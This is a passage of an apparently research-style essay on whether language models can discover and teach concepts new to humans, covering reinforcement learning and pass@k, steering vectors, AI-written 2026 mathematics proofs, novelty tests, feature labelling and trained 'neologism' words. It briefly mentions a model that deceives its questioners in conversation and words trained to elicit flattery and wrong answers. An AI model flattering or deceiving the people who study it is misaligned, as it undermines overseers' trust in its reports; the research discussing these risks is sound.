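These experiments refute the claim that an imitator can never beat its teachers, but they are weaker evidence of new concepts. No single player has the combined skill, but a majority vote can choose only moves that many players already favour. If 45% of players make the same natural-looking mistake and 40% find the best move, the model will make the mistake every time. Most players would have rejected AlphaZero's most interesting moves, so a vote would not have chosen them.

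The comparison with a vote is inexact because nearly every position after about move 15 is new and has no earlier votes to count. The model has to select which earlier positions are relevant, and it could do this using distinctions that no player has drawn. The experiments don't show whether it does.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Imitation is usually only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Nobody needs to have written those solutions before, so the sceptic's first premise doesn't cover all the training data. Researchers disagree about how much this stage adds.

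Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

Yue and colleagues' Limit-of-RLVR study (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training often raised the chance of success in a single attempt, while the chance of at least one success in many attempts stayed about the same or fell. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen.

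| | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 99% | 80% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 96% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model could already solve both problems given enough attempts, and training removed its rare solution to problem B. If this is typical, reinforcement learning mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to produce solutions it could already write. The token swaps in *Sparse but Critical* support this, since the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three.

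However, a model given many attempts can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. On problems like these, a base model's high pass@k is weak evidence of sound reasoning until someone has read the successful solutions.

The theoretical argument against new abilities is that training can reward only what a model already produces. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* agrees that in standard training, the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum that leads up to hard problems through easier ones, and argues that this can take a model beyond what its base version could do. It uses a reasonable criterion, which is that the trained model must solve problems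 that the base model failed to solve with the same large number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. In its theory and experiments, training improves the model at small sub-tasks it can sometimes solve, and the model then combines these skills into reasoning that the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even a thousand attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a success. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time.

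By the pass@k criterion, this model has gained a new ability, although it could do every step from the start. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to 59% is a new ability by any practical standard. But when the aim is to find unfamiliar concepts, it matters more whether any of the five steps, or the plan that connects them, is something people didn't know. Pass@k can't be used to determine this, because it counts solved problems regardless of the ideas used to solve them.

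### A direction that was already there

Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other developers had trained to reason at length. The trained version often backtracks: it stops, expresses doubt about what it has written and tries something else. The researchers investigated whether the base model already contained anything related to backtracking.

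They collected 300 reasoning traces from the trained model and ran the base model over the same text. They averaged the base model's activations at layer 10 over a window about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, then subtracted the average over the full traces. Adding this vector to the trained model made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as a vector from the trained model's own activations. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector didn't simply raise the logits of those words, so it probably represents something more abstract than vocabulary.

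The researchers conclude that training put an existing representation to a new use. The steering results support this well, because a direction computed entirely from the base model changed what the trained model did. The cosine similarity of 0.74 between the two vectors is weaker evidence than it seems. One model is a modified copy of the other and both processed the same text, so their average activations should be similar anyway. That similarity also leaves about 45% of one vector's squared length unaccounted for by the other, and this remainder could represent something new.

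The study found only part of the mechanism. The direction was active in many contexts and did not reliably predict when the model would backtrack. Doubting a step is also a familiar human habit that appears throughout the training text, so it is unsurprising that a base model represents something related to it.

This result is also limited as evidence about reinforcement learning because the trained version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned to reason by imitating traces from a stronger model. The experiment therefore shows what imitation did with an existing representation. To learn what reinforcement learning adds, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a model that had learned from rewards alone and look for useful directions that have no counterpart in the base model.

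### New constructions in the mathematics of 2026

The mathematics manuscripts released in October 2026 show what a finished model can do, whatever the right account of its training. They cover 372 families of problems, many of which specialists had failed to solve for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that a single model produced them, mostly from one prompt per problem. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of computation for each one it solved.

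The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best-documented case of a new idea. The conjecture is that for certain systems of equations, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations, even when some assignment satisfies 99%. The equations have the form $x_i-x_j=b_{ij}$, with arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. A fast method for this task would give fast methods for a large class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

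Attempts to prove the conjecture rely on codes, which write a value in a redundant form so that a few random checks can expose a false one. The Hadamard code, for instance, lists whether the sum of each possible selection of bits is odd or even, so the two-bit message 10 becomes 0101. Earlier attempts used this code or a much longer one called the long code, and the limitations of each stopped them from progressing. The model's proof uses a different code. Xie describes its main device as a large hidden alphabet with added noise. The noise rarely changes how an honest answer decodes, but it exposes certain dishonest strategies. Xie found no precedent for this device, and the proof does not depend on any other manuscript in the release.

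Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof the day it was released. That night she sent messages about it to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She described a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it "alien craziness". Some of that strangeness came from the writing, which she could not follow without help from another AI model. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

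Her description soon became less exotic. Over the next three weeks she studied the proof with an OpenAI model and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. In a talk abstract that Aaronson posted at the end of October, she summarised the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". On November 4 she explained the new code in a public lecture of about three hours, but did not reach the analysis of why false answers fail the checks. The idea was new to leading specialists, but they could learn it within a month and describe it in terms they already had.

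The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder for people to follow. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the formal version was soon cut to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and that Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument. The proof's length makes it slow to learn, but so far there is no sign that it contains an idea mathematicians cannot learn.

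### How new the ideas are

Some of the October release is less original than the new code. Xie lists several constructions that closely resemble earlier work the manuscripts don't cite. One manuscript on charged particles uses a quantity related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning mentions that work six times, but the finished paper never does, so someone who read only the paper could have thought the quantity was new. Xie's judgments of novelty are also provisional, because they came from an AI model that read each proof and searched the literature to varying degrees.

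Some of the new devices have already been useful elsewhere. Xie took a lemma from a proof about circuits with three layers of gates and used it to prove a lower bound for circuits of every fixed depth of three or more. The lemma therefore seems to count as a concept in the AlphaZero researchers' sense. Quanta Magazine describes a similar case, in which techniques related to an AI result on one of Paul Erdős's problems helped solve other important problems within days.

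Sceptics can make the narrower claim that AI is good at combining insights from the whole literature but still worse than people at truly novel leaps. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* sets out this view and quotes the phrase "LLMs can't jump" from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Xie's survey gives it some support, since it found new devices within proofs but no new foundational theory or conjecture. But OpenAI had asked the model to solve problems that people had already stated. That task hardly called for a new theory or conjecture, so their absence is weak evidence that the model couldn't produce one.

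Combining known ideas is also hard to distinguish from making a leap. Once explained, the new code for the Unique Games proof consists of a known code and a noise test, but most human inventions would also look like combinations once explained. The original argument was that a language model can hold nothing people don't already know. If that means a model can't produce an idea new to humanity, the proof refutes it.

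This doesn't show which stage of training made the discovery possible. The model that wrote the proofs had almost certainly learned from rewards as well as from text. A sceptic could still argue that a base model, trained only to predict human writing, would never have found the new code, and nothing in the release rules that out.

### In the activations or in the text

Producing a new idea is different from already holding it, and the difference matters for concept discovery. Most people can multiply 48,317 by 9,264 with pencil and paper. They know a procedure, but the product isn't in their heads before they work it out on paper. The model could have produced the new code in the same way, through hours of written reasoning in which it tried constructions, found their faults and repaired them.

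If so, examining the model before it began would not have revealed the code. While the model was writing the later parts of the proof, its activations must have represented the code in some form, because it was working from the definition in its context. But a network will represent any clear definition it reads. A fresh copy of the model, without that text, might have no representation of the code.

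AlphaZero's training repeatedly fed the results of search back into the network, so an idea that helped in thousands of games had thousands of chances to change what the network predicted before searching. Reinforcement learning can do something similar for a language model when the same idea helps with many problems. A construction that solves one famous problem doesn't get this repetition unless developers later train the model on the proof, and then the concept would be in text that people could read too.

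Even so, the model must have favored some constructions over others. If a proof involves 20 choices with ten options each, there are $10^{20}$ possible paths, too many for a blind search to cover in three hours. The model's preferences are the nearest equivalent to AlphaZero's assessment of a position before it searches, and they are the most likely place to find a concept that humans have not named. But they might also be ordinary mathematical judgment that the model learned from human text and applied faster and more persistently than any person could.

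In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems, in one case by proving that non-sofic groups exist. An earlier post by Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two other models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, have since proved this in ordinary chat sessions. This makes it less likely that Astra's proof came from a single lucky search, and suggests that several models have the necessary judgment. It does not show that they share a particular concept, because they may have used different constructions. Knowing that such groups had been proved to exist would also have made the later searches easier.

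A more informative experiment would give fresh copies of one model the same problem many times, without access to the published proof. If most successful attempts reached the same unusual construction by different routes, the model probably had a strong tendency towards it from the start, and researchers could look for that tendency in the activations at the points where the attempts first turned towards the construction. If each success used a different construction, the ideas more likely came from the individual searches. Outside researchers can't yet run this experiment on the Unique Games problem. OpenAI has published the proof, its formal version and a summary of the model's reasoning, but the comparison would require complete traces, including those of failed attempts, and access to the network itself.

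## How to show that a concept is new and teach it

If researchers found such a tendency in a model's activations, they would still have to show that people lacked the idea behind it and could learn it. The chess study tested novelty by comparing AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on human games, which made some sense because AlphaZero had learned without human games. But a language model learned most of what it knows from human text, so its activations on human text already draw on nearly all its concepts.

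Style is another obstacle to showing that a concept is new. A bishop on g5 looks the same whether a human or a program moved it there, but a language model's paragraphs differ from human ones in their headings, stock phrases and sentence length. A vector for any of these differences could be mistaken for a concept unknown to humans.

The calculation also works less well for language models. At AlphaZero's layer 19, neither set of games used much more than half of the 16,384 possible directions. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 entries, and several thousand tokens of varied text will probably use every direction. If all the directions are included, those from either kind of text can reconstruct any vector perfectly, so the novelty score is zero. If only the main directions are included, the score reflects whatever varies most in each kind of text, which may well be style.

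### Three other comparisons

Researchers could compare a base model with its reward-trained version on the same text, and count a vector as new if the trained model's activations describe it well and the base model's don't. But the base model is a poor proxy for what people know. Reward training may teach the model something found in any textbook, which this test would count as new. The test would also miss a connection that the base model had already drawn between scattered reports, even if no person had ever noticed it.

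A second option is to compare human and model-written proofs of the same theorem. Another model could first rewrite both in one style, though it might replace a strange step with a standard one. Translating both into Lean would keep the steps, but the results would also reflect the translator's choice of commands. A harder problem is that even perfectly translated proofs can differ in familiar ways. For example, one can prove that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 by writing it as a product of three consecutive integers or by using induction. If the human proof used induction and the model's used the product, the comparison would make a very old idea look new.

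The third option is to train a model on text up to some date and look inside it for an idea that people found later. This is the most attractive of the three because the right answer is known. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* mentions a version suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which would test whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity.

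*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to build such a model. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. It scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25% and a modern 4-billion-parameter model scores 51.6%. Text from after the cutoff also leaks easily into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified the US president in 1936. Later knowledge can also leak in when a model is taught to follow instructions, because developers often use answers written by modern models. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words. We would learn little if a model this weak failed to find relativity,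 and would suspect a leak if it succeeded.

Checking the cutoff is difficult too. One common check measures whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports that the probability also falls in models of older text without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test.

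Disguising a known discovery may not stop a modern model from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation of existing results. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the theories had their usual names, but in only 48% when the researchers renamed every identifier, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had mostly been recognising theories from the history of science. Its accuracy on relativity stayed at 100% even after the renaming, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ still identified the theory.

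Using results published after a modern model's cutoff avoids most of this. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested whether models could produce chemical formulas and DNA changes from such results. Their theory also explains why novelty is worth little by itself. If $\gamma$ is the average probability that a plausible but unseen statement from the model is true, then

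$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected errors}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the model makes nine errors for every discovery. A novelty filter accepts both errors and discoveries, so researchers should establish that a concept is useful before filtering for novelty. The discoveries in these experiments are single formulas and sequences, which a model could reach without any new concept.

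These comparisons can help choose candidates, but none of them can show that an idea is new to everyone. A claim of novelty also needs a literature search and a test of whether specialists can already solve the problems the idea is supposed to help with.

### Labels made of existing words

Many promising candidates may never get that far, because researchers usually label features automatically. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which resembles the one in *What's In My Human Feedback?* A language model describes a feature in 10 to 20 tokens, and the description is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity in other text.

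Suppose a feature responds to a useful kind of proof step that has no name. The labelling model is given excerpts from algebra and number theory and writes "mathematical proofs". Most proofs don't activate the feature, so the description scores badly and the researcher discards the feature as uninterpretable. If most of the excerpts mention primes, the model may instead write "prime numbers", which scores well, and the researcher classes the feature as a familiar idea. Either way, the researcher misses the new concept. Searching for new concepts this way is circular, because the procedure accepts only features that existing words describe well, and those features then turn out to be familiar.

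Longer descriptions are only of limited help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation $h$ into a passage of English and another to turn the passage back into an activation $\hat h$. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This objective doesn't require readable text. The text stays readable because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the describing copy for drifting from that starting point. An idea that such summaries can't express is therefore unlikely to appear plainly in the text.

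A successful reconstruction doesn't show that the description is right, either. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does, much as a shelf number can identify a book without revealing its subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

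The descriptions can still reveal things a model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had to infer attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text. But a native language already has a name, so inferring it is weak evidence that the method would reveal a concept that has no name. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the technique to differences between a model and its fine-tuned versions, which could help rule out familiar changes.

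Another tool links each direction it finds to a single token in the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this tool cannot read most of a model's features. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends such readouts to phrases. This might catch a new combination of known ideas, but the method still ranks candidates made of existing words.

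Information that the descriptions leave out could be a clue to a new concept. A researcher could test a concept vector on the original activations $h$ and again on the reconstructions $\hat h$. If it ranked 90% of new contrast pairs correctly on the originals but only 50% on the reconstructions, the English text would have lost whatever the vector represents. The lost information could equally be a trivial detail, such as the position of a comma, so this test makes sense only for vectors that have already proved useful.

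### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for such concepts. It starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. A new word lets people refer to a machine's concept before they understand it, and discourages them from assuming that a feature related to "sentiment" matches the human idea. Unlike a vector, a word can combine with other words, as in "a short answer that is good in the machine's sense".

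One objection is that existing language is enough, since a longer description can always replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that conversation would be hopelessly slow if people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient. It gives little reason to think that machine concepts can't be put into words, but the proposal doesn't depend on that stronger claim.

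The first experiments each added one trainable word to Gemma, an open model from Google. Two of these words conveyed human ideas to the model. One made Gemma keep to requested lengths far more often. The other, for diversity, made it vary its answers when guessing a number from 1 to 9. Without this word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of finding a random target in 100 attempts.

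The third word was meant to convey a concept from the model to people, rather than from people to the model. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Asking for "extremely good" answers with this word gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for "extremely not good" ones gave 3.2. Gemma usually gives a 4, so the word may not have improved on ordinary answers. Much of the gap could come from refusals, which Gemma often scored lowest and which the negated word could produce. Even so, the researchers learned something about the model's standards by reading the answers it wrote when prompted with the word.

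### Training one word in a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They add a new token to the vocabulary and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt $x$ comes with an answer $y^+$ that shows the concept and an ordinary answer $y^-$ that doesn't. Training changes only the new token's embedding $e$, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input:

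$$\min_e\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\Delta(y^+)-\Delta(y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\Delta(y^+)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_e(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $p_e$ is the model with the current embedding and $p_0$ is the reference model. The first term is the DPO loss, although the paper prints a plus sign where DPO has a minus, presumably by mistake. The second term rewards making the good answer more probable in absolute terms. With $\beta=0.1$, if training raises the log probability of the good answer by 10 and lowers that of the ordinary one by 10, the two terms are 0.13 and 0.31. If training lowers the good answer's log probability by 10 and the ordinary one's by 40, the first term falls to 0.05 but the second rises to 1.31. Without the second term, training would favour this worse outcome, in which the good answer becomes less probable.

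In the main experiment, researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model what each word meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check its answers, they replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. They call this test plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each version of the prompt closed.

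| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers, and most of the long descriptions did nearly as well. But plug-in evaluation measures only one effect of a description, so a description can do well without having the same meaning as the new word. For example, the description for wrong answers called for replies made of random words or strings of characters. These replies scored higher for wrongness than the training examples did, even though a random string is not the same as an incorrect answer.

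It is also unclear how much of each description came from Gemma's understanding of its new word. Gemma answered a 12-item questionnaire, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a single instruction. Gemma's answers could display the concept as well as describe it, so Gemini may sometimes have worked out the meaning from examples. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened for the word "like". A useful control would give Gemini only ordinary answers that display the concept, without any answers to questions about its meaning.

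In an informal test, the model gave a strange-looking synonym, "lack", for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, but a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing. Both models come from Google, so the result may be weak evidence about language models in general.

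Other synonyms may come from the word whose embedding was used to start training. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its listed synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training each new word again from several different starting points would show which synonyms belong to the concept.

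In a harder test, the researchers trained three new words together. One asked for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, meaning those to which Gemini gives a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. The last is the closest to a machine's own concept, because another model's probabilities define it. The "likely" word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. However, the word for short answers produced them 72% of the time, so the "likely" word may have worked largely by making answers shorter. Hewitt and colleagues point out that answers were rarely short when they asked for "likely" and "numerical" together. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were "likely", which fits the explanation that the word works through brevity.

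A researcher would apply the method to a mined concept by using the better branches of its contrast pairs as $y^+$ and the worse branches as $y^-$. The new word would name the concept without anyone having to describe it, which avoids the circularity of automatic labels. Its meaning would also include any other difference between the branches, such as length, so the pairs still need nearby negatives. Even if the word works much better than its description, the concept may still be easy to put into words. The word for frequent use of "like" beat its description by 71 points, although one sentence is enough to describe that concept.

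### Learning from the model in conversation

Even if a word controls a model, people still have to learn what it means. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that the model could teach them. In agentic interpretability, a model takes initiative in a conversation, keeps track of what the person understands, and helps them form a better picture of how the model works. They imagine a talking chess program that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, introduces a concept under a made-up name, and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. By contrast, the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study saw only the program's calculations and could not ask questions.

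This is a proposal, and it depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues warn that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and recommend methods that inspect the network directly for high-stakes safety work. They add that questioning a model while changing its activations might expose contradictions. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation behind an answer. It also notes that results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the path each conversation takes.

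Kim and colleagues propose testing what a person has learned by asking them to predict how the concept applies in new cases. For example, after discussing which answers a model rates as good, the person would predict its ratings of answers they had not seen. This shows whether they understand the model, but a person could learn to predict a model's mistakes as well as its correct ratings. For a concept meant to help with mathematics, the better test is whether the person can solve more problems, because a program or an expert can check the solutions without trusting the teacher.

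### A teaching test with a fair comparison

The chess study's comparison of machine students is a starting point, but its random positions may simply have made poorer lessons than the concept's prototypes. A test for a language model's concept should match the concept examples with random examples of equal difficulty. For each concept example, the researcher would choose another problem from the same subject that has a solution of similar length and that the student solves about as often before teaching. The same teacher model should write the solutions for both sets, so that both groups of students see the same style.

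The student could be an earlier version of the model that reasons competently but usually fails on the concept's problems, even when asked to work carefully. After training separate copies on the two sets, the researcher would test both on new concept problems and on other problems of equal difficulty. Write $A_{CC}$ and $A_{RC}$ for the accuracy of the concept group and the random group on concept problems, and $A_{CO}$ and $A_{RO}$ for their accuracy on the others. The gain specific to the concept is

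$$G=(A_{CC}-A_{RC})-(A_{CO}-A_{RO}).$$

If the concept group scores 52% and the other group 40% on concept problems, and they score 45% and 42% on the remaining problems, $G$ is 12 − 3 = 9 points. The 3 points subtracted are a general benefit of better lessons.

A third group could learn from textbook examples of the closest named idea. If this group did as well on the concept problems as the first group, the mined concept would probably be the familiar one. This tests novelty by students' performance, so nobody has to describe the concept first. Specialists who have learned the concept can then search the literature for it much more easily.

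The main difficulty in testing people is recruiting enough of them. Suppose teaching raises accuracy from 40% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group must give about 170 independent answers. If each person answers 12 questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 30 people. Few fields have 60 leading specialists with several hours to spare, so strong graduate students are a more realistic choice for a first test.

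A crossover design would need fewer people. Half would study examples of concept A and random examples matched to concept B, the other half would study examples of concept B and random examples matched to concept A, and everyone would be tested on both concepts. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability largely cancel. If a model teaches through conversation, it should spend the same amount of time on both sets of examples, and the learners shouldn't know which set is which.
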